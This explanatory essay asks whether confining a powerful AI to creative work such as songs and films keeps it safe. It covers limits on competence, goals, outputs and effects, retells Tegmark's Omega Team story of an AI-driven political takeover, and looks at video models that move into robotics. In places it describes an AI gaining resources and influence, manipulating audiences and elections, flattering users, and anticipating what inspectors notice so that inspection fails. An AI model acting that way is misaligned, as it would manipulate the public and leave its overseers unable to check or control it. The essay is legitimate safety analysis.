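# Restricting a capable AI to creative work, and whether its indirect effects undermine the restriction

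## What does it mean to restrict an AI to one domain?

Domain restriction is a proposed way to make a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safe by confining it to one kind of task. The developer picks a field where mistakes seem likely to do little harm and keeps the system out of everything else, so the system does not need to behave well in every possible situation. Researchers and companies have suggested medicine, driving and translation. Another candidate is creative work, meaning fiction, music, images, film and games made for an audience. The closest thing to a detailed plan for restricting an AI to creative work comes from fiction, in Max Tegmark's story of the Omega Team, whose AI makes films.

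Restricting an AI to writing songs is attractive because a song cannot open a dam or empty a bank account. But people, markets and other machines respond to songs. A hit can fill concert halls and take up data center capacity, its chorus can be sung at political rallies, and companies may train their next models on whatever is popular. Whether such effects defeat the purpose of the restriction depends on exactly what the developer restricted, and "only songs" can mean at least four things.

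### Four things a restriction can limit

- A *competence limit* restricts what the AI knows or is able to do.
- A *goal limit* restricts what its developers train it or tell it to achieve.
- An *output limit* restricts what it may release or act on.
- An *effect limit* restricts how much its work may change the world.

None of these four limits implies another, so a developer can't impose the easiest one and assume the rest will follow. Four imaginary songwriting AIs show this, each subject to only one of the limits.

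The songwriter with only an output limit is a general-purpose model behind a filter that passes lyrics and audio and blocks everything else. The model is still able to write malware, even though the filter would block it. Its operator may have trained it to raise a party's share of the vote, and songs can serve that goal. The filter also doesn't limit how many people play the songs it passes.

The AI songwriter with only a competence limit was trained only on scores and recordings, so it cannot write code or plan a budget. Its owner rewards it for the hours people spend listening, releases its songs without reviewing them, and doesn't limit the size of the audience. Even with such narrow knowledge, the system could find songs by trial and error that people struggle to turn off.

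The songwriter with only a goal limit aims only to write good songs, but it also has a broad education, an internet connection and a bank account. More computing power might improve its songs, so it rents some. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an innocuous goal can still lead an agent to subgoals such as preserving itself and gaining power, because these help with many other goals.

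The songwriter with only an effect limit has either an audience of at most a hundred people or an *impact penalty*, a term in its objective that lowers its score the more it changes the world. It may also write code or legal advice, for any purpose, as long as the effects are small. The limit also conflicts with its job, because it must avoid writing hits, which have large effects.

The limits also differ in how easily anyone could check them. An output limit is the easiest, because a person or a program can inspect each file before release. A competence limit is harder to check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what a modern AI can do after training it and do not specify it beforehand. The paper is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably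 safe for a given use. It lists capability-based and constraint-based claims as separate types, though it expects them to overlap in practice. For the songwriter, "it cannot write malware" and "it cannot release malware" are different claims that need different evidence.

An AI's goals are even harder to check. Bengio and colleagues describe *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the right behavior in training and safety tests but the wrong behavior after release. Most effects of a song also appear only after it is released.

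### Where the idea comes from

The idea of giving a very capable AI only narrow jobs is older than today's chatbots. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is the Task AGI, an artificial general intelligence that pursues a series of limited goals set by a user. *Limited AGI*, a page on Arbital, a site that hosted much of this early work, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie. The argument for its safety is that a system with limited jobs may need only limited material and cognitive powers, so its designers can leave the rest out. Arbital summarizes this approach as "don't run the search", as opposed to running it and making sure that the right answer comes back. For a songwriting system, never looking for ways to manipulate a listener is better than finding some and discarding them.

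Arbital also lists two obstacles. Gaining more power and skill helps with almost any task, so designers would have to suppress the tendency to seek them throughout the system. And a general intelligence doesn't have separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't adjust its ability in each domain separately. The second obstacle looks serious for an AI songwriter, because the ability to write a moving lyric may also let it write a deceptive email. The page also mentions a related proposal called "behaviorism", which would keep an AI from modeling other minds in any detail that its designers have not approved. That rule would suit a songwriter poorly, since guessing what a listener will feel is a large part of the craft.

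Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, including developing new services, with no need for a single central mind that has its own goals. Drexler argues that limiting a system's task does not require limiting what it knows about the world. For example, a translation system that knows more can translate better and still do nothing except translate. He therefore drops the competence limit that Arbital hopes for and relies on the limited task for safety. He still sees risks, including "seductive and addictive applications", and expects that competition might favor systems whose messages are perversely appealing. Both concerns apply to entertainment at least as much as to translation.

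Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* gives the same hope a more mathematical form. The world is described by a long list of variables, and the state space is the set of all their possible values. An optimizer is anything that pushes the state toward some target. A *domain-limited* optimizer pushes along only some of the dimensions, however hard it pushes there. For a songwriter, the state can be written as (x, y), where x is the songs that exist and y is everything else. The ideal songwriter chooses x very well and leaves y alone. Dovetail compares this to electricity. The current in a cable could do great damage outside it, but engineers understand cables well enough to know that the current will stay inside. Dovetail offers this as a hypothesis and thinks that systems theory might supply the missing definitions. It also allows that some systems may stay within their domain only for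 a time.

The comparison with electricity fits some jobs much better than others. Electricity is useful without leaking out of the cable, but a song has to leave the studio to have listeners. Once people hear it, y depends on x, so strongly optimizing x also changes y by an amount and in a direction that nobody chose. A domain-limited optimizer in Dovetail's sense could design bridges on a disconnected computer for years, but it is much less clear that one could write popular songs.

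### Who proposes restriction now

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to keep developers from building such systems by capping computation and imposing strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. He calls AI outside this category Tool AI. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. An AI that wrote songs at a superhuman level and could do nothing else would, like AlphaGo, be highly capable but narrow.

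Aguirre, a leading advocate of narrow tools, accepts that a tool can be dangerous. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build, he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger: both are dangerous, but the chainsaw's owner can manage the danger. He asks that any autonomous system come with a guarantee on its scope of action, meaning a probability and a reason to believe it. One can imagine a probability for an AI songwriter's outputs, for example the chance that it ever sends anything other than audio. It is hard to see how anyone would estimate one for a song's effects on a country. In the same chapter, Aguirre predicts "addictive AI-generated content" tailored so that one particular person consumes it compulsively, and he counts this form of entertainment among the significant threats that would remain even if nobody built AGI.

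Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of agents. They split agency into three "pillars": *intelligence*, the ability to acquire and use knowledge; *affordances*, the actions open to the system; and *goal-directedness*, a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program that prefers winning is goal-directed, while a classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities is not, unless its designers give one class double weight. By the same reasoning, a model that only predicts the next note of existing songs has no such goal, but one that its owner tunes to get more plays does. The paper's central claim is that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers it describes, and that removing any one would therefore eliminate most of the risk of losing control.

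Their main proposal is a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without having goals, but they also consider narrow agents. A developer can train such an agent on a limited dataset or distill it from a general model, then confine its actions to its specialty, such as driving a car. They think such agents might operate safely if their abilities are limited enough, though some risk always remains and several narrow AIs could collude. Drexler was less worried about collusion. He argued that among superintelligent question-answering systems, it is fragile and easy to disrupt.

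The three pillars correspond to limits on competence, outputs and goals. None corresponds to a limit on effects, because effects are not a property of the agent. To limit effects, Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail, a second, non-agentic AI that estimates whether a proposed action could plausibly cause harm in the short or long term. A guardrail for an AI that drives a car would mostly have to predict collisions within the next few seconds, while one for an AI that writes songs would have to predict how the songs would affect culture.

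Microsoft has adopted the language of restriction. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, described the aim as systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on their autonomy. His best example is medicine. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of the case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solve at most about 20 percent. A series of focused systems like this, he says, poses less severe alignment and containment problems. His claim is plausible for diagnosis. But another of his three examples is a companion that helps everyone learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and also serves as a creative sounding board. It is hard to say what such a system's domain would exclude.

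Microsoft's record since then is mixed. In March 2026 it moved Suleyman over to in-house models and superintelligence. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* connects the move to the company's wish to depend less on outside suppliers. A few months later, Microsoft launched seven models at its developer conference. According to TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* (2026), they covered images, voice, transcription and code, and included the company's first reasoning model. A reasoning model is not obviously domain-specific. By August, Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, was talking to Mary Jo Foley about building frontier models and tuning them for specific industries (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026).

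In September, Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must stay within their authorized scope, accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and never engage in harmful manipulation at scale, whatever an operator or user wants. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* says a model should fail a task if finishing it would break a rule. A Greek report, InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), adds that the company accepts it may have to sacrifice generality, autonomy or capability, which is close to Aguirre's list of three.

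The Code is still a draft. Microsoft AI has not trained any current model on it and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rules in these press accounts are mostly output limits and goal limits. They would allow one general model to serve every industry if it stayed within the scope each operator authorized. They would therefore restrict a model less than the domain-specific design in Suleyman's essay would.

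### From the song to the world

Creative work affects its audience, then a market or an institution, and through that the wider world. Suppose the AI's song becomes popular. A streaming company orders more servers to meet demand, a political party plays the chorus at its rallies, and a rival developer collects the recordings to train its own music model. Eventually, chip prices, votes and the abilities of another company's AI are all slightly different than they would have been.

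The *direct effects* of the song are the changes inside the domain: the song exists, and people hear it and like it or don't. An *indirect effect* is a change outside the domain that happens because people, markets or other machines respond to the work. Limits on competence, goals and outputs apply to the AI or the file it hands over, and only an effect limit covers what happens after that.

Bengio and colleagues face this problem with a system far more constrained than a songwriter. Their Scientist AI outputs only probabilities, yet a published election forecast can change how people vote. Part of their answer is to train the system toward a single correct probability for every question, which leaves it no room to choose an answer for its influence. This approach doesn't carry over to songs, because thousands of different ones could satisfy the same request equally well. A songwriting system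 with any preference about the outside world could act on that preference when choosing among them.

An *aimed effect* is an indirect effect that the AI selects its works to bring about. An *unaimed effect* follows from the works although nothing in the AI selects for it. To tell them apart, suppose the AI, or the training that shaped it, ranks possible works by a score, and let E be some change outside the domain. Then suppose the works are ranked again under the condition that none of them can cause E. If the same works still rank highest, E was unaimed, but if some lose their place because they no longer cause E, it was aimed.

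If a panel of critics scores an AI songwriter on craft, a streaming company's order for servers to host the songs is an unaimed effect, because the critics would have ranked the songs the same way without it. If the score is instead based on hours of listening, habit-forming songs will score higher than others. Listeners' habits are then an aimed effect, even if nothing inside the model represents a habit and nobody at the company wanted listeners to form one.

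People can also aim the AI's work at an outcome. If a campaign manager picks a song the AI has already written for a rally, the AI did not aim at any resulting shift in the vote. If she instructs the AI to write whatever will shift the vote, the AI is aiming at that effect, and she has also removed the goal limit.

### When an indirect effect undermines the restriction

Every widely heard song has indirect effects, so their mere existence cannot count against the restriction. Some standard has to sort the ones that matter from the rest, and none of the works above supplies it. The following test is a working definition made for the present question. An indirect effect undermines the restriction if either of these holds:

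- it gives the AI or its successors resources or influence that the restriction was there to deny them;
- it causes the kind of harm that the restriction was there to prevent, beyond what human-made works would cause.

"Successors" here means later AI systems that inherit something from the restricted one, whether its code, its earnings or its works as training data. A few invented cases show how the test applies.

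| What follows from the song | Kind of effect | Does it undermine the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners enjoy it | Direct | The test does not apply |
| Listeners take up the guitar | Indirect, unaimed | No |
| Royalties flow into an account that the AI controls | Indirect, aimed if the AI writes for the money | Yes, if the restriction was there to deny it money |
| The record company spends its profits on training a stronger, unrestricted model | Indirect, probably unaimed | Yes, if the restriction was there to hold back such models |
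| Some listeners copy a dangerous stunt from the lyrics | Indirect, unaimed | Only if preventing such harm was the point, and the AI's songs cause more of it than human songs would |

Whether an AI's indirect effects undermine a restriction depends on what the restriction was for. A developer who fears losing control of an AI will look first at money, computing power and political influence, while a government that fears mass persuasion will look at what listeners come to believe. The same song can undermine one restriction but not the other, so whoever imposes a restriction has to state its purpose in advance for anyone to test whether it has been undermined.

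The comparison with human-made works will be the most disputed part. Without it, any song that made listeners sad would count as a safety failure. The comparison should be between all of the AI's works and the works people would have made without it. If an AI released a million songs a day, and each swayed a listener as much as a human song does, comparing individual songs would show no difference, even though their total influence may be enormous. The total effect is harder to measure, and for some effects nobody has measured it.

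No such comparison applies to resources and influence. Human songwriters grow rich and famous, and nobody had planned to keep them from it.

The test also applies whether or not the AI aimed for an effect. A server that a streaming company buys for ordinary business reasons can train a successor just as well as one that the AI schemed to obtain. Aiming does matter for the remedy, because a developer can often weaken an aimed effect by changing what the system is scored on. An unaimed effect would not change, so the developer would have to restrict the release of the works or persuade the people who respond to them to respond differently.

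## Why would anyone choose creative work as the safe domain?

Songs, films and stories look like safe work for a powerful AI because they are digital, people can inspect them before release, nobody has to consume them, mistakes do little harm, and they can earn money. China now offers a large trial of all five properties, because its studios use AI to make most of the country's *micro-dramas*, which are short serialized shows for phones. The video models they use are much weaker than the AI that safety researchers worry about, so the trial is better evidence about the products than about the danger.

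Because the work is digital, the AI needs no robots, laboratory or factory to produce it. The AI hands over a file, and a video player only plays that file.

Anyone can watch a film before its release and follow what happens in it, and a large country could inspect every new micro-drama even at the present rate of production. Global Times' *China's micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* (2026) gives a total of 430,000 new micro-dramas for the first eight months of 2026. Zhang (2026), in *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality*, gives 490,000 for the first nine, which means roughly 2,000 new titles a day in September. *Guixu*, a science-fiction series that one person made with AI, has twelve episodes of about eight minutes each. If every new title ran that long, about 400 people working eight-hour shifts could watch each day's titles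 once.

China's broadcasting regulator requires platforms to label AI dramas and vet them throughout production. But according to Global Times, platforms had taken down 68,000 micro-dramas for breaking the rules by mid-September. Those titles were already online, so vetting before release either missed them or never happened. Inspectors can also only check what is in a film, such as a face used without permission or a vulgar scene, and nobody can tell from watching it whether it will change how a million people vote.

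Audiences can ignore AI films, and they mostly do. Zhang quotes Huang Qiang of the technology company Kunlun Tech, who counts only about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 micro-dramas, or 0.5 percent. China's first fully AI-generated cinema film, *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, took around $180,000 in its opening weekend from more than 10,000 screenings, or less than $18 a screening. Its reported budget was $1.5 million (Lang, 2026, *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days*).

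That failure cost the studio money and hurt nobody, whereas a wrong diagnosis or a badly designed bridge can kill. Failures are also getting cheaper. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) reports that premium AI short dramas cost about a tenth as much as comparable live-action ones in the first quarter of the year. But flops are the harmless kind of mistake, because people can switch off films they dislike. That freedom protects them least from films they can't stop watching. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, an AI series by a team of six, has passed 4 billion views, and a very capable AI would presumably make many more such hits.

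The last property, money, matters because an owner who earns nothing from a restricted AI will be tempted to lift the restriction. The analytics firm DataEye, cited by Xinhua, put China's AI short-drama market at more than 22 billion yuan for the first five months of 2026 and forecast 40 billion yuan, about $6 billion, for the whole year. The companies that supply the AI don't always profit, however. OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora in March 2026, when it was reportedly losing millions of dollars a day. The shutdown caused *Critterz*, an animated film that was supposed to use Sora, to miss its planned debut at the Cannes festival, according to Landymore in *OpenAI’s Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles*. Its producers still say 15 people can make the film in nine months, while an ordinary production would need at least 200 people and three or four years.

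### The Omega Team

MIT physicist Max Tegmark included these attractions in the story that opens his book *Life 3.0*. Nautilus published an excerpt, *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), which covers the plot from the first launch to a world government.

The Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, launches an AI called Prometheus on a Friday morning. Prometheus is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems but far faster. It redesigns itself repeatedly, and by nightfall the team puts it to work making money. Prometheus starts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks such as transcribing audio. The team doubles its money every eight hours until it is earning about $1 million a day, the most it can earn there without drawing attention.

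Computer games look like the best business to try next. The team thinks one game could bring in $250 million in a week and a range of them could soon earn $10 billion. A cybersecurity specialist talks the others out of it because the games would have to run on customers' own machines with full access to the hardware, and nobody on the team fully understands what Prometheus' code might do there. The same risk rules out most other software. The team keeps Prometheus off the internet and wants to release only things that people can understand, so it looks for valuable, purely digital products that meet this condition and picks animated film. Animation also spares the team awkward questions about who the actors are.

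Prometheus starts out bad at making films and learns by watching them. After a few hundred, it can predict quite well what reviews a film will get and which audiences will like it. By Sunday night it has made a fantasy comedy that brings some of the team to tears. The team's streaming site opens the following Friday. The first episode of each series is free, the others cost 49 cents, and each episode ends in a way that leaves viewers eager for the next. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month of launch and passes $100 million after three months. A year at that rate would bring in more than $36 billion, about six times the 2026 forecast for China's AI short-drama market.

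The team then expands well beyond film. It hires engineers to build data centers around the world from Prometheus' blueprints. Other engineers and scientists work from Prometheus' research reports, and within two years they produce better computer hardware than any before it. The team keeps that hardware secret and uses it only to upgrade Prometheus. It also sells new batteries, drugs and robots through companies it controls through intermediaries.

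Within a year the team opens news channels, which it runs at a loss to win people's trust. About two years after the launch, it begins using its media to persuade. Its blockbusters dramatize nuclear war, and its popular shows include likable characters from rival nations. Parties with the team's political program win one election after another with candidates Prometheus selected. Eventually an alliance of the team's companies takes over most of the work of national governments.

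### Which steps needed only films?

An AI that made films and did nothing else could have brought about some of these steps but not others.

| Step in the story | Could film-making alone produce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Yes | Viewers pay for the episodes |
| Knowledge of audiences | Yes | A film-maker needs it and gains more of it with every release |
| Better rendering methods | Yes, if the domain includes the tools of the trade | They make each episode cheaper to draw |
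| Sympathetic characters from rival nations | Yes | Characters are part of any film |
| The growth plan | No | It is business strategy |
| Data-center blueprints | No | They are engineering |
| Chip and hardware research | No | It is physics and manufacturing |
| Choice of candidates | No | It is political strategy |

Prometheus is a general system, and film is the first large business that its owners run with it. Nobody in the story restricts it to film. In the Nautilus excerpt, Prometheus gives the team a step-by-step growth plan during its first week, before most of the films exist. The owners ask it for whatever they need, and they planned from the start to take over the world. So the takeover isn't evidence that a restriction fails when people keep to it. If the owners had let Prometheus make only films, they would have had to plan their companies, design their data centers and choose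 their candidates without it.

They would still have had $100 million a day, though, and could have hired human engineers to build data centers and human scientists to improve chips, only more slowly. If they had then used the new machines to train a stronger Prometheus, the profits would have undermined any restriction meant to hold back such a successor, even if the AI had made nothing but films. A developer who wants to deny a creative AI resources therefore has to limit how the owners use its profits as well as what the AI does.

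It is hard to decide whether rendering methods count as creative work. Prometheus makes its episodes cheaper by improving the algorithms that simulate characters and draw scenes, which a studio would call part of film-making. But an AI that can write those algorithms can also write software for many purposes outside film. A domain that covers everything that helps to make a film therefore covers a good deal of software engineering. The domain could instead cover only the finished film, but then people or other AI systems would have to supply the tools.

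The team puts sympathetic characters into its shows to ease conflict between particular countries, so their political effect is intended. An AI that aimed only at good drama might write the same characters because rivals who like each other make an interesting plot, and any political effect would then be unintended. Tegmark compares the team's characters to the sympathetic minority characters who, in his account, helped the civil rights and gay rights movements. Experiments would be needed to find out how much such characters change people's views, because a work of fiction can't show that.

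The Prometheus story also can't establish how much money or influence a real film AI would gain. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the story depends on one small team finding a simple, general way to make a machine smarter, keeping it secret, and having no close rivals. He points out that progress in most technologies has been gradual and teams have had only modest leads. He also doubts that skill at programming AI would lead so quickly to other skills. People mostly learn particular skills and transfer them poorly, while Prometheus goes from programming to first-rate animation in three days with modest data and hardware.

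If Hanson is right, an AI film-maker will have to share its audience with many others. The Chinese market already looks more like that than like the Prometheus story. According to an industry report described by Zhang, AI had raised output, lowered the share of breakout hits and intensified competition. Such crowding would keep any one AI from earning as much as Prometheus does, although all the AI film-makers together could still have a large influence. The problem of profits would also remain, because an owner with a profitable film business could spend its revenue on more powerful AI even without a secret breakthrough.

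### The case for a domain without people

Some researchers would pick almost the opposite domain. Evan Hubinger's *STEM AI* would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internals, to ensure it thinks about nothing else. The hope is that an AI that knows little about people will be worse at tricking them. The idea resembles the "behaviorism" described on Arbital.

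Kumar and Garrabrant set out the reasons in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use *human model* to mean a model of what people want, what they approve of, or how they think and behave. They don't regard their case as decisive, but they want more research on safe AI that works without such models.

One of their arguments is that inspecting an AI's work is more reliable when the AI knows what is good but not what looks good to people. Suppose an AI is to design a transit system for a new city, and its developers first try it on imaginary cities, where its designs look sensible. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, and this is more likely if such designs are easier to produce than good ones.

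Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where the score is a less fair measure of knowledge if the student studied old exam papers instead of the subject. They describe the problem in terms of *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more an AI's outputs reflect the judgment of the people who check them, the less independent the check is.

A film that people enjoy has already done much of its job, so looking good and being good are closer to the same thing for films than for transit. But a safety inspector wants to know whether the film is harmless, and an enjoyable film can still be harmful. An AI that can predict how viewers will react to a thriller may also be able to predict what an inspector will notice. If so, its skill at writing for people weakens the inspection that made creative work attractive.

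Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. If a programmer got a plus or minus sign wrong, the AI could pursue the opposite of its intended goal. An AI meant to solve puzzles would probably become useless, but one whose goal depended on a detailed model of human preferences could start producing whatever people hate most. They also think a system with accurate models of people is close in design to one that uses those models to manipulate people.

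Monitoring an AI's reasoning raises a related problem. If an AI that works on physics starts thinking about its operators' moods, that is a clear warning sign. An AI that writes novels thinks about moods all the time. Its overseers would have to distinguish attempts to understand readers from attempts to manipulate them, which is difficult because an effective sad scene arguably involves both.

By this standard, fiction is close to the worst choice of domain. A good screenplay requires a detailed understanding of society and of what people find entertaining, so Prometheus has to study films and their reviews before it can make one. Human feedback would add to that understanding, and the makers of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* already use viewers' responses to refine later episodes. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely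 to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. A film AI would almost certainly learn from human text and video.

The argument against choosing a STEM AI instead is that technical work can be dangerous even if the AI doing it knows nothing about people. A STEM AI might predict how proteins fold or design nanotechnology, and its discoveries could cure major diseases. They could also give the AI's owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, or make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. A model that thinks only about technical problems might build other models that aren't limited to them. A very capable model that wanted resources would also have a reason to learn about the people who control them.

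The Omega Team could have used a STEM AI for the data-center blueprints and chip research, which an AI film-maker could not have supplied. It would have been much less help with likable characters or electable candidates. Restricting an AI to film therefore makes more sense if the developer mainly fears new weapons or faster AI development. A developer who mainly fears manipulation would do better to choose mathematics or physics.

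Avoiding human models also has drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to give an AI useful work, or even to describe the work precisely, without telling it something about what people want. People who correct an AI's reasoning step by step also reveal a lot about how they think, so a developer who wants the AI to stay ignorant of people may have to give up some of that supervision.

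A developer could also look for creative work that requires less knowledge of people than fiction does. Composing instrumental music or designing mazes might need only a rough idea of the audience. The AI would probably still learn something about people because, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out, abstract puzzles contain information about their designers.

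## Can an AI be excellent at creative work and weak at everything else?

It depends on the kind of creative work. A developer could probably build an AI that composes excellent background music and has little other knowledge. An AI novelist would be much harder to build that way, because a good novel can draw on almost anything people know. Film falls in between, and companies are already turning video models they built for entertainment into robot controllers.

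### Why skills come in bundles

Arbital points out that a general intelligence has no separate modules for cars and planes, and the same applies to creative skills. It adds that people who want to limit an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion" probably misunderstand how such a system works. Designers would first have to understand the system's inner processes well enough to know which abilities can be separated. For example, the ability to track what each character in a mystery knows and wants may be inseparable from the ability to run a scam.

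The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith weighs the case for specialized systems in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He worries about AI that makes plans, understands how power would help with them, and outperforms people at tasks that bring power. Specialization might make such an AI easier to keep safe. An AI skilled at one kind of science but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy would seem much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. Specialized products can also work better. For example, the best cameras and flashlights outperform the ones in an iPhone.

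People still carry an iPhone instead of a separate device for each task, though, and Carlsmith gives several reasons why AI may also end up general. One general system can be cheaper to create and store than many narrow ones. It also adapts better when the task changes, and its user doesn't have to coordinate several specialists. Training methods favor generality too. OpenAI's GPT-3 first learned to predict text in general, and developers then tuned it for specific tasks such as coding. Carlsmith thinks starting with general training might be necessary for jobs that offer few examples to learn from, such as running a company. A film studio could still combine narrow AIs for scripts, pictures and voices, but he warns that well-coordinated specialists can end up acting as one fairly general agent.

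Specialization also doesn't help much if the specialty itself is dangerous. Carlsmith's examples include a system so good at social manipulation that it can turn an election. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes the same point about GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for extreme flattery. It describes the model as arguably an example of powerful emotional manipulation that may have contributed to several suicides. The imaginary cancer researcher is safer because it can do its job without persuading anyone. Moving an audience is much closer to persuasion, so an AI storyteller could be dangerous even if it were weak at everything else.

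### What each kind of creative work demands

The table below ranks five creative tasks by how much an AI would need to know about society and individual minds to do each one very well. The ranking is an informal judgment made for this report. In the table, "physics" means the behavior of objects, bodies and light.

| Task | Physics | Society | Individual minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background music loop | Almost none | The conventions of a genre | A rough idea of which sounds people find calm or lively |
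| Illustration | Light, perspective, anatomy | Clothes, buildings, symbols | Faces and poses |
| Film scene | How things move, fall and break over time | How people behave in a given place and period | What each character wants and notices from moment to moment |
| Novel | Enough to keep events plausible | Law, money, work, history | What characters believe, including about each other, over hundreds of pages |
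| Interactive character | Enough to act in its setting | Whatever the user brings up | Its own character's mind and that of the person it is talking to |

The tasks rank differently for physics than for the other two columns. A film scene needs more physics than a novel does, because a novelist can write "the glass broke" and let the reader imagine the splinters. Each task also has easy cases. An abstract animation needs little knowledge of society, and a game monster that only growls needs little psychology. But a developer who permits "films" or "games" as a whole also permits the hard cases.

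The step from writing a novel to playing an interactive character may matter most for safety. A novelist has to guess how readers in general will respond and finishes the book before most of them open it, whereas an AI playing a character gets a reply from one particular person after every line and can adjust the next line to suit them. The concern about AI that models people is therefore greatest here. Such characters can also easily be used outside entertainment. The video company Runway (2025) offers animated characters that react with facial expressions and gestures while listening and speaking, and suggests using them for tutoring and customer support as well as games.

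### Video models can do more than make videos

A model that learns enough physics to make convincing films can use some of it for other tasks. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), who work at Google DeepMind, tested this on the company's video generator, Veo 3. They gave Veo an image and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video that began with the image. One test used a picture of a maze, which nobody had trained Veo to solve, and asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the path to a green one.

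Wiedemer and colleagues tested the video model Veo 3 on 62 tasks, twelve times each, and measured seven tasks in more detail, generating 18,384 videos in total. Veo 3 could show some objects floating and air resistance slowing others as they fell. It could also trace the outlines of objects, remove backgrounds and work out which items would fit in a backpack. Within ten attempts, it found a valid route through 78 percent of five-by-five mazes, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

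Models built for one visual task still do better at it than Veo 3. On a standard test of finding edges in photographs, Veo 3 scored 0.77 even with a generous ten attempts, while the best specialized system scored 0.90. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instruction. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the sudoku puzzles. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate language model, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone.

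*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) is more cautious. Its researchers tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of reasoning, such as rotating objects and noticing visual details, with six videos for each prompt. They concluded that the model showed only "some potential" as a visual reasoner.

Both studies are about a year old. Veo's developers trained it to make videos, and it also learned to solve mazes. A rough maze solver isn't dangerous, but the jump from Veo 2 to Veo 3 suggests that these unplanned abilities can grow quickly as the videos get better. A developer who wants a competence limit on a film AI would have to keep testing it for skills that nobody meant to teach it.

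### From entertainment to robots

Film skills transfer furthest in *world models*, which are trained to predict how a scene or situation will develop. A game can use one to draw the next room as the player walks in, and a robot can use one to predict what will happen if it pulls a mug toward the edge of a table.

Runway started with tools for making videos. In December 2025 it released GWM-1, a family of world models built on its video generator, Gen-4.5. One version creates places to explore, and another creates talking characters. The third predicts what a scene will look like after a robot moves in a certain way, so developers can test control software without a physical robot. The Decoder's *Runway unveils first "General World Model" alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades* reports that Runway plans to merge the three, and that Google DeepMind, which makes the Genie world models, considers this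 kind of model central to its plan for reaching AGI.

By September 2026 Runway was offering one product for both markets. Its *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a system in which a player can type a command for a sword slash or a flood and see it happen immediately. Runway lists interactive entertainment and simulations for training robots among the system's uses.

The same month, the company announced a model that controls robots directly. According to Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), the company built it on the same large-scale video training as its world models, because recordings of robots at work are scarce and expensive while ordinary video is almost unlimited. In one comparison, Runway trained one model on web video and another on video of remotely operated robots, then fine-tuned both (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). The first placed objects with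 an error of 16.1 centimeters and the second with an error of 16.0, which is not a significant difference. A robot with an error that large would still miss the table fairly often when putting down a cup. These are the company's own figures, and only selected partners have the model so far.

*Runway*, an essay that Runway's co-CEO Germanidis co-wrote for a newsletter the company sponsors, describes the company's video, interface and robot models as applications of one base model, each with different training added on top. If that is right, Runway's film and robot work share most of their expensive early training.

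Other companies are doing similar things. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains how developers turn a video model into a *world-action model*, which predicts what a scene will look like and outputs the robot's movements. Recent models of this kind often start from Wan, a family of video generators. In June 2026 NVIDIA launched a world model called Cosmos 3 and a coalition to develop such models further. The coalition's members include Runway, the image-generation company Black Forest Labs and several robotics firms, according to IT-Online's *NVIDIA launches open frontier foundation model for physical AI* (2026). De Witte's *World Models* describes how his company, General Intuition, trains models on clips of people playing games, labeled with the players' actions.

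A film AI still can't operate a robot arm until someone trains it further on recordings of robot movements. Its owner could refuse to do that, but if the owner publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), anyone with enough robot data can do it instead. Runway plans to publish the weights of Praxis-1.

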